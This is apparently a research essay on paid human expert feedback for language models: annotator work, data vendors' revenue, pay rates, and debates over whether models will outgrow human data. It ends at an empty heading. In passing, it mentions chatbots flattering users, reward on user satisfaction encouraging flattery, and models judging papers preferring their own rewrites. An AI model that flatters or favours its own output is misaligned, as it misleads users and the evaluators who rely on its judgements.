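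Automatic scores can also exaggerate what the substitution achieves, as they did in MENLO. Only a few of these studies had people compare the trained models' outputs, and none trained a second model on new expert judgements to measure what they would add.

The published texts that Li and colleagues used are the cheapest of these human sources, because people wrote them for other reasons and a developer needs only a few to revise a rubric. But they exist only for the kinds of work that people publish. For a restaurant's weekly rota or a reply to a worried patient, a developer would have to ask someone who does that work.

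## What hired writers and journalists are asked to do

Developers usually hire writers and journalists through data companies, which recruit them, give them instructions and check their work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as such companies, and journalists are among their recruits. Much of the public evidence about the work comes from workers' accounts and leaked instructions. These sources are useful evidence of what the tasks involve but weak evidence of what the models learned, because annotators rarely see the model their work trains.

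### Writing, rating and correcting

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of them helped train language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating outputs. In an advert for writers, *Freelance Journalist*, Mercor asks for realistic prompts and polished answers in a voice that suits the occasion, so that a casual Slack message doesn't read like a news explainer. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes Katya, who was out of work when Mercor hired her to write prompts, ideal answers and criteria for grading answers. Hundreds of people worked on the project, and each task took several hours.

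Other writers judge text that a model has produced. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a laid-off car journalist, spends 20 to 30 hours a week critiquing AI-written articles, according to Outsource Accelerator. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, described her work for Outlier in Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025). She works in 30-minute blocks, reading real, anonymised chats and scoring the chatbot's answers against a rubric. For example, she checks a cover letter's grammar and tone and whether it includes the experience in the job description, or whether an answer about Hamlet's soliloquy fits current scholarship. Everyone at Outlier whom Nieman Lab interviewed said fact-checking was a large part of the job, so the companies may value journalists' research skills as much as their prose.

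*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked instructions for hundreds of contractors who review ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. A reviewer reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers. The reviewers also discourage ChatGPT from flattering users and from presenting itself as human. In RubricBench, models were bad at working out what the user wants, so it makes sense to have a person do this first.

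Some of these jobs also rely on native speakers' judgement. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes an interview with Khaleda Khan, a journalist in Canada who spent six months at xAI working on its chatbot, Grok. She corrected transcripts of speech in many accents, worked on Grok's Hindi and Urdu, and flagged unnatural phrasing and unsuitable tone. She also traced how Grok had arrived at its answers and corrected made-up facts, especially about politics and crime.

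Bettina Blass, a freelance journalist in Germany, wrote rules for a start-up's tool that turns press releases and police alerts into news articles. She had to spell out things journalists take for granted, such as putting the most important facts first. Her rules went into the tool's prompts, so they could work without further training of the model.

The other two journalists in the Reuters Institute's article did work that required much less journalistic skill. Darius Osborne checked AI-generated videos for Meta, looking for visual errors and inappropriate content, and felt he was not using his journalism skills at all. Bisma Farooq, in India, anonymised images, identified text as Urdu or English, and flagged incorrect language.

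### One task from start to finish

The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025) describes the work in more detail. Its author, an editor, worked for a large data company until September 2025. Recruits read long documents on how to rate answers for accuracy, style, safety and how well they followed instructions, then took an online test.

In the editor's first project, each task began with a search for a public-domain image that a chatbot would have to reason about, such as a royal family tree, where a user could ask how two people were related. The editor then wrote the question and an ideal answer. Some tasks needed a longer conversation, with two or three questions that built on one another without repetition, and it was often hard to find an image with enough detail for that.

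A timer started when a worker opened the task. The editor remembers having up to three hours for the longer conversations. That was tight with the image search included, so some workers looked for images beforehand without pay. Anyone who ran out of time could lose hours of work and the pay for it, even if the platform had caused the delay. The editor sometimes submitted a task with less than a minute left.

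The company then reviewed and audited the task before passing it to a client whose name the workers never learned. Workers could lose their place on a project for low reviewer scores or for working too slowly. The editor's team leader said the quality was high but the company was unhappy with the speed. Workers were not supposed to use all the time on the timer, though the editor never found out how much they should use. The instructions kept changing without warning. On many later projects, the editor had to accept a lower rate for the extra time, prepare without pay or hand in poor work.

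Little of this task required an editor's skill. Finding pictures and inventing puzzles took up much of the time, whereas LAMP's writers spent theirs correcting prose. The problems with deadlines and instructions also occur at other companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, covers unpaid training, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure.

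Reviewing can take up a lot of experts' time. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend, R, who wrote maths problems for Outlier while at university. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every problem and its answer, and half of R's tasks were reviews of other people's problems.

### How expertise gets lost

An expert's judgement can reach the model only if the evaluation form has a place to record it. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, Sun (2026) mentions a writing evaluator for Scale AI, which owns Outlier, who was instructed to count exclamation marks as a measure of tone and to grade fan fiction on its "factuality". Any two people will count the same number of exclamation marks, but a writer who finds a letter of condolence too cheerful can't record this if the letter has none.

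*Project Omni*, an unsigned and undated set of instructions for comparing a chatbot's answers, gives language more weight. Annotators score each answer's fluency from 1 to 3 and mark it down if it reads like a translation. An answer that scores 1 cannot be the preferred one. However, the document gives two conflicting explanations of the scores. The first gives a 1 to phrasing that is grammatical but unlike what native speakers would say. The second reserves the 1 for answers that users can't understand and gives a 2 to those that only sound translated. Two annotators following the instructions could therefore disagree about whether an answer containing a literal translation such as "it rains ropes" can be preferred.

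The same document has a garbled Spanish paragraph with a corrected version beside it. The corrected version has mistakes that any Spanish speaker who proofread it would have noticed. It says *a la tiene* ("to the has") instead of *a la tienda* ("to the shop"), and a later verb is in the wrong tense.

A subtler problem is that the client's name is kept secret. Journalists normally want to know who an article is for, but Katya and the Spinoff's editor had to write ideal answers without knowing which company's chatbot would learn from them. A good prompt can describe the reader, but it won't describe how the developer wants its chatbot to sound.

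Some experts use AI to do the work they were hired for. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. One had done this and shared what looked like a letter dismissing them over the "authenticity" of their work. Another said companies let people go for this "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox it forbids the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

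Contractors who review other contractors' work have to spot AI text by eye, because their instructions call detection software unreliable. They look for repeated words, too many dashes and work finished very quickly, though an experienced writer may also work quickly and use a lot of dashes. The instructions tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern, but they also bar reviewers from telling people why they are suspected. A wrongly accused writer would therefore struggle to defend themselves.

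A fourth contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too. The Bradley-Terry formula supports that doubt. Suppose careful annotators pick the better of two drafts 80% of the time, and a saboteur always picks the draft a careful annotator would reject.

| Annotators | Better draft wins | Gap between the drafts' scores |
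|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 1.39 |
| One saboteur in 300 | 79.8% | 1.37 |
| 10% choose at random | 77% | 1.21 |
| 10% are saboteurs | 74% | 1.05 |

Even in the last case, the reward model would score the better draft higher, though the smaller gap would make training less effective. Bad instructions do more damage because everyone follows the same ones. If the instructions lead all 300 annotators to count exclamation marks, more judgements will only make the reward model better at counting them.

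### Three explanations for bad writing

Sun interviewed researchers, engineers, authors and data workers for a March 2026 essay in *The Atlantic* about why language models write poorly. She gives three reasons: good writing is hard to evaluate, AI companies' other priorities get in the way, and good writing depends on life experience.

She thinks the first may be the easiest to fix, since a developer can hire a better writer to design the rubric. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen objected, paraphrasing Immanuel Kant, that taste is precisely what a rubric can't capture. Foody, who runs Mercor, replied that people with taste could compare pairs of answers instead, until the model had learned their preferences. This avoids having to define taste, but it discards the experts' reasons,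 which seem to have been valuable in Ye and Benton's experiment.

Sun goes further and says that a language model can already evaluate stories. She cites *Art or Artifice?*, but that study is evidence against her claim, because the models' judgments had almost no correlation with the experts'.

Her own experience is more encouraging. She turned her working methods as an editor into a rubric for Claude and taught it her taste before asking for its opinion. Claude used to tell her to remove casual language, but now it treats slang as part of her voice. She rates its advice as highly as that of many human editors she has worked with. This suggests that an expert can put a good deal of personal taste into words that a model can use. It doesn't show that Claude can recognise good writing in general, because she was judging advice on her own drafts by her own taste.

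More feedback wouldn't fix the second problem, because the developer decides which feedback to collect and how to use it. Foody said that Mercor generally aims for answers that heavy users of AI products would like, which may not be what the top 1% of poetry experts consider good. To improve a model's poetry, he would look more for people who can write popular work than for poets with long academic training. This is a reasonable choice for a company that serves ordinary users, but it could lead to quite different prose from what experts would choose. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, lay judges tended to like the prompted models' writing that experts rejected.

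Feedback could help with part of the third problem. Sun is mainly concerned with non-fiction, for which she talks to people in person and sees things for herself. An editor can teach a model that a scene needs more detail, but the model still has to get the detail from somewhere. It can make something up in fiction, but in journalism that is the fault Khan was correcting. This is less of a problem for Blass's tool because a police alert already supplies the facts. Sun's customised Claude helps by pointing out where her reporting is thin, but she still has to do the reporting.

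### How soon a correction takes effect

None of these accounts includes how long a model took to stop making a mistake after someone corrected it. circe's account comes closest. R gave a model a maths problem and the final answer, and the model tried to write out the reasoning that led to it. R marked and corrected the first wrong line, and the model tried again from there. A complete solution typically took up to three or four corrections.

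This is fast, but the model had R's corrections in its context and its parameters had not yet changed, so it could have made the same mistake on the next problem. A developer might later train a model on these corrections, but R would have no way of telling whether the training had worked. circe trains models on this kind of data but doesn't give figures for how quickly they learn from it.

Foody said that once researchers have a good test, they improve a model's score remarkably fast. Mercor sells such tests, so Foody has an interest in this being true. On Mercor's own test of professional work, GPT-5 scored 64%, and he put the improvement over the previous year's GPT-4o at 25% to 30%. That improvement covers many skills at once, and he didn't say how much of it came from experts' feedback.

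Khan doesn't say in her interview whether Grok stopped using the phrasing she flagged. Grok had the most unnatural phrasing in Ray and colleagues' tests, which included Hindi. Those tests don't show that her corrections failed, because Grok might have been worse without them, and she may have worked on a different version from the one tested.

The way companies choose tasks also skews annotators' impressions of progress. Outlier didn't pay R for problems that the model solved quickly, so he had to keep looking for ones it got wrong, however much it improved. Carla McCanna, a journalism graduate who worked for Outlier, told Nieman Lab that doing the job makes you realise that "AI models still need us". She may be right, but someone whose job is to find faults will keep seeing them even as the model improves. A developer could measure progress by saving the prompts that produced a particular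 mistake and rerunning them on each new version of the model.

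## Pay and demand for expert feedback

Developers rarely publish how much a correction improved a model, but some of what they pay for corrections is public. If expert feedback in general were losing its value, developers should eventually spend less on it, but so far they have been spending much more. This increase is not conclusive, because total spending can rise even while developers stop buying one kind of expertise after another.

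### Mercor's growth

Mercor, the company that hired Katya, is the best-documented example. It started in 2023 as a service matching engineers abroad with American companies, and moved into training data when AI developers asked for help finding experts. The 2025 figures below come from Contrary Research, which analyses companies for investors. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

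| Date | Annualised revenue | Paid to contractors each day | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $75 million | – | $2 billion |
| October 2025 | $450 million | More than $1.5 million | $10 billion |
| Summer 2026 | More than $2 billion (June) | More than $4 million (August) | – |
| November 2026 | – | – | $20 billion |

Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, takes the June figure from a post by Foody, Mercor's co-chief executive. The August figure comes from The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which reports 30,000 contractors. That is about $133 a day per contractor. In October 2025, a similar number of contractors shared $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each, so the growth seems to have come from more hours or higher rates per contractor, rather than more contractors.

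Most of these contractors must work part-time. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) reports that 30,000 people work for Mercor in a week. If so, and if Mercor pays out seven days a week, the average contractor earned about $930 a week in August, or about 11 hours' pay at the October 2025 average of $85 an hour. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, describes a network of more than five million experts "getting paid" to train models, but well under 1% of them can be working in any given week.

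Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, points out that Mercor's headline revenue is gross, so it includes the money Mercor passes on to contractors. If Mercor paid out $4 million every day of the year, it would pay contractors about $1.46 billion and keep about 27% of its $2 billion revenue. That fits the 35% markup on contractors' pay that Contrary Research reports for early 2024. The October 2025 figures fit less well, because paying out $1.5 million a day would come to $548 million a year, more than Mercor's annualised revenue at the time. Perhaps Mercor paid contractors only on working days, or the two figures came from different months of very fast growth.

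Gross revenue is the more useful measure of demand because it is what customers spent. Investors seem to expect revenue growth to slow. They valued Mercor at 22 times its annualised revenue in October 2025 and at no more than 10 times in November 2026.

### A few customers and short projects

Most of Mercor's revenue comes from a small number of AI developers. Contrary Research lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among them, and warns that any one could cut Mercor's income sharply by hiring its own experts or switching to model-generated data. According to Dina, Mercor lost Meta as a customer after a data breach in spring 2026. Annualised revenue still passed $2 billion in June, so other customers seem to have made up the loss.

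Such decisions affect contractors more directly. According to 凤凰网, Katya had been working for two days when her project was paused. A few days later, a supervisor told the hundreds of people working on it that the project had ended. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat.

Within days Mercor offered her another job, with an induction call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. This time she rated conversations between a chatbot and its users instead of writing ideal answers. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

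Outsiders can't tell whether a customer cancelled a project because it had learned all it could, changed its plans or found a cheaper supplier. Mercor's system also makes it easy for customers to stop and start projects, because Mercor can assemble a new team quickly. An AI interviews applicants for about 20 minutes, and Mercor reuses the results for similar roles.

In October 2025, workers brought a class action in California against Mercor and OpenAI. They claim that the companies wrongly treat employees as contractors and fail to pay overtime, and that Mercor put intrusive monitoring software on the workers' own computers. If the workers win, human feedback will cost more, and developers will have a stronger reason to use models as judges where they can.

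### Surge AI, Scale AI and the whole market

Some of Mercor's growth came from taking a rival's customers, so not all of it is evidence of rising demand. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, until then one of the largest data companies. OpenAI and Google took their work elsewhere because they did not want a competitor's partner handling their unreleased models. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* reports that Google alone had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. Adarsh Hiremath, Mercor's other co-chief executive, said that start-ups rarely see their biggest competitor "torpedoed overnight".

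But the market must have grown as well. Sacra estimates Scale's annualised revenue at $1.5 billion at the end of 2024, and Mercor's was $75 million two months later. By June 2026, Mercor's revenue was larger than those two figures combined. Surge AI is unlikely to have shrunk enough to offset this, because it was also picking up Scale's former customers.

The available figures for the other companies are older and come from outsiders. Contrary Research puts Surge's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion, which would have exceeded Scale's $870 million. Sacra's estimate for Scale is much higher, at least partly because it projects a full year from the end of 2024. Contrary Research also puts Invisible Technologies' 2024 revenue at $134 million. Micro1, a newer company, went from $7 million in annualised revenue at the start of 2025 to $100 million in December.

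Contrary Research cites an estimate that total spending on data labelling was $3.8 billion in 2024 and will rise to $17.1 billion by 2030, but doesn't say who made it. Surge, Scale and Invisible would account for $2.2 billion of the 2024 figure, so that figure is at least plausible. However, data labelling includes a lot of work that doesn't need experts, such as tagging images. The estimate also leaves out experts whom developers employ themselves.

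Developers now buy simulated workplaces, such as Surge's CoreCraft, as well as judgements. Anthropic's leaders have reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on these simulations in 2026. Experts write the tasks and grading criteria, but some of the money must go to the engineers who build the software.

Scale has kept shrinking. In July 2025 it dismissed about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and 500 contractors, according to Jackson (2025) in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*. A year later it appointed a new chief executive from Google Cloud. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets the choice as a turn towards business customers. In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens more jobs from the team that serves leading AI developers, according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data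 Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, who cites a Business Insider report.

These cuts are poor evidence that feedback is losing value. Scale's interim chief executive attributed the first round to changes in demand, but customers had just left because of Meta, and they kept buying feedback from other suppliers. The December cuts are harder to interpret. Faisal suggests that the biggest developers are doing more of their data work themselves. If so, experts might have as much work as before, but with a different employer. Scale says it is still investing in this part of its business, and is aiming for revenue above $1 billion in 2026.

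Investors are still putting money into the industry, as in the September deal that Deutscher (2026) reports in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. But Mercor and Scale are trying to sell to ordinary companies, which could mean that they see a new market or that they don't want to rely on AI developers. Jai Das, whose firm invested in Mercor, told Riley that he expects companies to buy more as freely available models become good enough to build on.

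### What the work pays

Headlines about pay usually feature the top of the range. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes offers of $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers far more adverts. The job board collects them from data companies' public listings, and on 4 December 2026 it had 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate. It calculates each company's median advertised rate in each field. The table shows the lowest and highest of those medians between 7 November and 4 December.

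| Field | Lowest company median | Highest company median | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | 17 |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI) | $141 (IXO) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | 18 |

Pay depends more on the company than on the field. This is partly because companies recruit in countries with very different wages. But among roles open to people in the United States, the best-paying company typically offers more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In the broad category of law, medicine and finance, pay ranges from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge. Categories that broad probably combine different jobs, such as checking a contract clause by clause and sorting legal documents by type.

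Pay for language work varies even more, with company medians for English running from $12 to $160 an hour. An English speaker who only judges whether a sentence sounds natural is presumably near the bottom of that range, and someone whose role also requires a professional background may be near the top.

The adverts give hourly rates but don't show how many people were hired or how many hours they worked, so these rates don't tell us what people earn. Someone who works four hours a week at $100 an hour earns less than someone who works 29 hours at $15.

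The second of those jobs is typical of the work reported in a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity. The workers reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Eight unpaid hours on top of 29 paid ones would reduce a wage of $15 an hour to less than $12. The sample is small and the union represents people in this industry, so these figures may not be typical. The survey also included people who rate search results, as well as those who train language models.

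By a rough estimate, Mercor's contractors average $930 a week, about twice the survey's $435, for less than half the paid hours. But the survey figure assumes the median rate and the median hours, while a few lawyers at $400 an hour can pull up Mercor's average. The typical Mercor contractor may earn a good deal less than $930.

### From generalists to specialists

According to Sacra, Scale grew by supplying large numbers of generalists to label images and text, but developers now want smaller groups of people with proven expertise, for example in reasoning and safety. Nvidia made the same change between HelpSteer and HelpSteer3-Preference. Contrary Research counts Mercor's early focus on highly skilled people among the company's main advantages.

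The difference between $15 and $85 an hour mostly reflects what people could earn elsewhere, rather than the same trend. A developer that wants a lawyer's judgement has to pay enough to draw the lawyer away from other work, even if that judgement improves the model no more than a copy-editor's would. A writer who has just lost a job may accept much less. Katya came to Mercor through an advert for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour, after AI had automated much of the content marketing she used to do. Low pay for writers could therefore come from a large supply of unemployed writers, even if their feedback is worth as much as before.

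Neither the survey nor the rate card gives rates for the same task at two dates, so they can't show that the market for generalists is weakening. The layoffs don't show this either, because Scale's December cuts fell on the team that works with leading developers, where specialised skills should be most in demand.

### Why developers pay once and benefit many times

When an expert spends half an hour on a critique, the developer pays for that half hour, whether it uses the critique to train one model or ten. Mercor's contractors sign an agreement that assigns their intellectual property, so they have no claim to later use. In the earlier cost example, 7,500 critiques from writers cost $187,500. The writers would earn the same whether the resulting model wrote a million stories or a billion, but the cost of feedback per story would fall from 19 cents to about a fiftieth of a cent.

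A data company can reuse feedback too, if its contract allows. The website where Foody announced Mercor's latest funding also lists "off-the-shelf data", which Mercor could sell to more than one customer. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Scale's Max Fenkell (2026) objects to suppliers who sell their best data to any buyer, and says Scale has turned down revenue from Chinese developers. Meanwhile, The Information reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win customers there, including Chinese ones.

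More often, rival developers keep their feedback private, which raises total spending because some of the money buys judgements that another company already owns. If five developers each hire physicians to write criteria for the same medical questions, the industry pays for the work five times.

Some knowledge is also hard to reuse. Foody distinguishes between knowing how people do a task and knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems and policies. An accountant's explanation of how to reconcile two ledgers is useful in thousands of firms, but one firm's rule that invoices above a certain amount need a second signature is useful only there, and only until the firm changes it. If Mercor succeeds in selling to ordinary companies, more of what it sells will be this company-specific knowledge, and each new customer will have to pay for its own.

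### Why the next judgement is worth less

For knowledge that does carry over, each additional judgement of the same kind usually teaches a model less. The hundredth annotator to reject "it rains ropes", for example, teaches it less than the first. Autodesk's work with architects showed that the decline isn't always smooth.

As a model improves, its developer looks for tasks on which it still fails. Mercor's tests have moved toward such tasks. The first version of APEX, the test of professional work on which GPT-5 scored 64%, came out in October 2025. It had 200 tasks that would take a professional one to eight hours each, with an average of 29 grading criteria per task. Three months later, Mercor released APEX-Agents, which gives models long assignments in a simulated office. Each of the leading models completed less than a quarter of the assignments on the first attempt, and the best completed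 only 40% with up to eight attempts.

Harder tasks tend to take more of an expert's time and often need a rarer expert, so spending can keep rising even if developers lose interest in each skill within a few years. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a developer buys feedback in batches of 1,000 hours and can buy one batch per skill each year. French speakers who correct idioms charge $30 an hour, accountants who correct tax returns charge $80, and lawyers who correct court filings charge $150. The model's tax returns aren't worth correcting until the second year, and its court filings aren't worth correcting until the third. Within each skill, every batch is worth half as much as the one before, and the developer stops buying when the next batch would be worth less than it costs.

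| Year | Value of a batch on idioms (cost $30,000) | On tax returns (cost $80,000) | On court filings (cost $150,000) | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160,000 | – | – | $30,000 |
| 2 | $80,000 | $400,000 | – | $110,000 |
| 3 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $260,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 (no purchase) | $100,000 | $400,000 | $230,000 |
| 5 | – | $50,000 (no purchase) | $200,000 | $150,000 |
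| 6 | – | – | $100,000 (no purchase) | $0 |

Over the first three years, spending rises almost ninefold, while the value of another batch of feedback on idioms falls by three-quarters. No one's hourly rate increases, but the average rises from $30 to about $87 because lawyers and accountants do a larger share of the work.

The French speakers earn $30 an hour until the developer ends the work without warning. A contractor who watched only the hourly rate would think that demand for idioms was steady until the project ended.

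After the third year, spending depends on whether a fourth skill becomes worth buying. If one does, at a higher price than the others, spending keeps rising. Otherwise, it falls to zero by the sixth year, even though every batch was worth more than it cost when the developer bought it. Foody claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Mercor's revenue fits this claim so far, but spending in the example also grows quickly just before it starts to fall.

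This year's revenue is therefore less informative than how long the supply of new skills will last. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with kinds of work on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. Many of these occupations share skills, however, so a model that has learned to prepare tax returns may need far fewer than 1,000 hours to learn payroll. If each new field took less feedback than the last, developers could get through the remaining occupations much faster than one would expect from their number.

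### How to recognise a general decline

In the example, total spending is a slow indicator. It drops by only 12% in the fourth year, and the rates for accountants and lawyers don't change. An observer could have noticed a change earlier by checking whether developers had started hiring for any new kind of work.

Tracking both pay and hours for one skill over time would also help. If pay for correcting French falls while developers buy more hours of it, more people are probably competing for the work, but if pay and hours fall together, developers probably want less of it. AITraining.jobs recalculates its rates every day, so after a year or two it could show how one company's pay for one field had changed, but it has no figures for hours. The data companies have those figures because they pay by the hour.

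Even a fall in both could mean either that the model has learned the skill and no longer needs anyone's judgement, or that another model now supplies the judgements. To tell which, a developer would have to count the judgements it still uses for each skill and record who or what makes them. Mercor already relies heavily on models. According to Foody, it spends three times as much on running them as on its employees' salaries.

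The most direct evidence would be how much a model improves for each extra hour of feedback, as judged by other experts in blind comparisons. Measuring this for each new model, on both an old skill and a newly added one, would show whether gains were shrinking only on the old skill or whether the new skill also offered less than earlier skills did when they were new. In the example, the first batch of feedback is worth more with each new skill: $160,000 for idioms, $400,000 for tax returns and $800,000 for court filings. If the first batch started to be worth less with each new skill, expert feedback as a whole would be losing value, even if developers were still spending more on it every year.

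## Arguments over whether experts will still be needed

Mercor's revenue shows that developers want experts now, but it doesn't show whether that will continue once models outperform the experts correcting them. Forecasts differ mainly on what a model could learn from after that point and who could tell whether it had improved.

### Training data above the human level

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a detailed account of how models might outgrow human data. It considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next. Sceptics object that the data needed for training can't grow that fast. Forethought divides the possible data shortages into three kinds.

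| Shortage | What the developer lacks | How an expert could help |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More of the same data | One more English speaker rejects "it rains ropes" |
| Quality | Better examples of a skill the data already shows | A novelist edits a model's paragraph |
| Coverage | Any examples of a skill | Someone records each step of building a financial model, when the developer had only finished ones |

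Experts earn their fees mainly through quality and coverage, since even a very small model can extend an existing set of labels.

Forethought's argument about quality depends on a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that a developer could easily get from experts or from things that people have built. So far, developers have been improving their data towards that ceiling. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Above the ceiling, there are no human examples left to copy, so a model has to produce better work than any in its training data, perhaps by reasoning for much longer about each problem. The next model then trains on the results.

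Forethought expects the extra work of making data to slow progress without stopping it. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, and this work adds 50% to each, they will take 18, 12 and 7.5 months. Each advance still takes less time than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

The arithmetic works only if the handicap stays about the same at every step, which Forethought assumes more than it demonstrates. The argument also requires models to recognize when they have produced something better. Forethought says that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, which is often true of software but much less so of prose. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 judged sections of scientific papers, they usually preferred their own replacements to the originals. A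 model with that preference could choose the worse draft of an introduction even after a week of thinking.

People can recognise better work than they can produce. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, trained writers preferred fine-tuned models' imitations of an author's style to those written by their peers. Training a language model with a reward model fitted to such choices could make it write better than any of the judges can. Forethought accepts a version of this argument, noting that experts already build training tasks that yield data better than experts could produce themselves. Experts' judgements should therefore stay useful for longer than their demonstrations.

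The world keeps adding to what a model needs to know, so new gaps in its training material keep appearing. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs as well as the paper that introduced it. A technique that an AI system invented last week would have no comparable material. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax" and expects models to make up for it by writing their own teaching material. A new tax law creates a similar gap on a smaller scale, since somebody has to work through the first returns before there are examples to learn from.

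For ordinary jobs, Forethought imagines a huge one-off effort to record people at work. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI system would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Covering the roughly 800 occupations Foody counts would take about 800,000 people, compared with the 30,000 who work for Mercor in a week. Most of them would do their usual work rather than judge a model's output. Where a role is specific to one company, the AI system would have to shadow whoever does it.

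This plan needs a learning method that learns as much from an example as a person does, which Forethought expects the explosion to produce. Forethought argues that such a method would work across different jobs because earlier learning methods have transferred well. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, used one method to master both chess and Go, and the Transformer works for images and sound as well as text. But a game of chess has a clear winner, so AlphaZero's success is weaker evidence about jobs in which people disagree over what counts as good work.

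### Learning from outcomes

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that expert feedback limits models. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. A model that learns this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would prefer rewards based on the results of acting on the answer. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from its student's exam results.

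People who argue that experts will not be needed find their best evidence in games and mathematics. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more using software that checks proofs. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents have since solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Experts could not have supplied those solutions as training data because they had not yet found them.

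In mathematics, a model's answer can be checked immediately and with little effort. In medicine, a patient's recovery may take months, and a model should not learn that a dose is dangerous by trying it on someone. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay, and give drug trials as an example of experience that can't happen overnight. A physician's rubric is useful here because it prejudges the model's answers, so the model can learn about consequences that would be too slow or too harmful to observe.

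It's harder to say what the outcome of a poem is. Silver and Sutton allow people's reactions to count as outcomes, and suggest that someone who has eaten a cake can give a better reward than an expert who has only read the recipe. By analogy, the outcome of a poem is its effect on a reader. But a novelist who judges a poem has read it and felt that effect, so for literature there is little difference between an expert's judgement and an outcome.

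Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes sales and likes, which would change whose judgment counts by giving most weight to the general public. General readers tended to like the prompted GPT-4o's prose, which trained writers rejected.

For an idiom, the obvious outcome to reward is whether the listener understood. Most English speakers who heard that "it rains ropes" would probably understand that it was raining hard, so the model would be rewarded despite the unnatural phrasing. Among Ray and colleagues' voice agents, Grok similarly completed the most customer tasks but had the most unnatural phrasing. A developer could instead reward the model when listeners took it for a native speaker, but that would again require native speakers' judgements.

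Outcomes also give little information about what to change. Suppose half of all readers finish a story, and a better ending would raise that to 52%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need nearly 10,000 readers for each version. Training can pool weak signals from many stories, so it wouldn't need that much certainty about each one. Still, an editor could read both endings in an hour and explain why one is weaker.

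Somebody also has to choose which outcomes to reward. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that combines measurements according to the user's goal and adapts when the user is dissatisfied, so that a little human feedback directs a lot of independent learning. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain how this would work, including which signal should take priority when two conflict. For example, a fitness plan might raise someone's daily step count while cutting their sleep, and the user may be delighted with it even if a physician would see a problem. Rewarding user satisfaction also tends to encourage flattery, which OpenAI already pays reviewers to discourage.

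### Experts who build training environments

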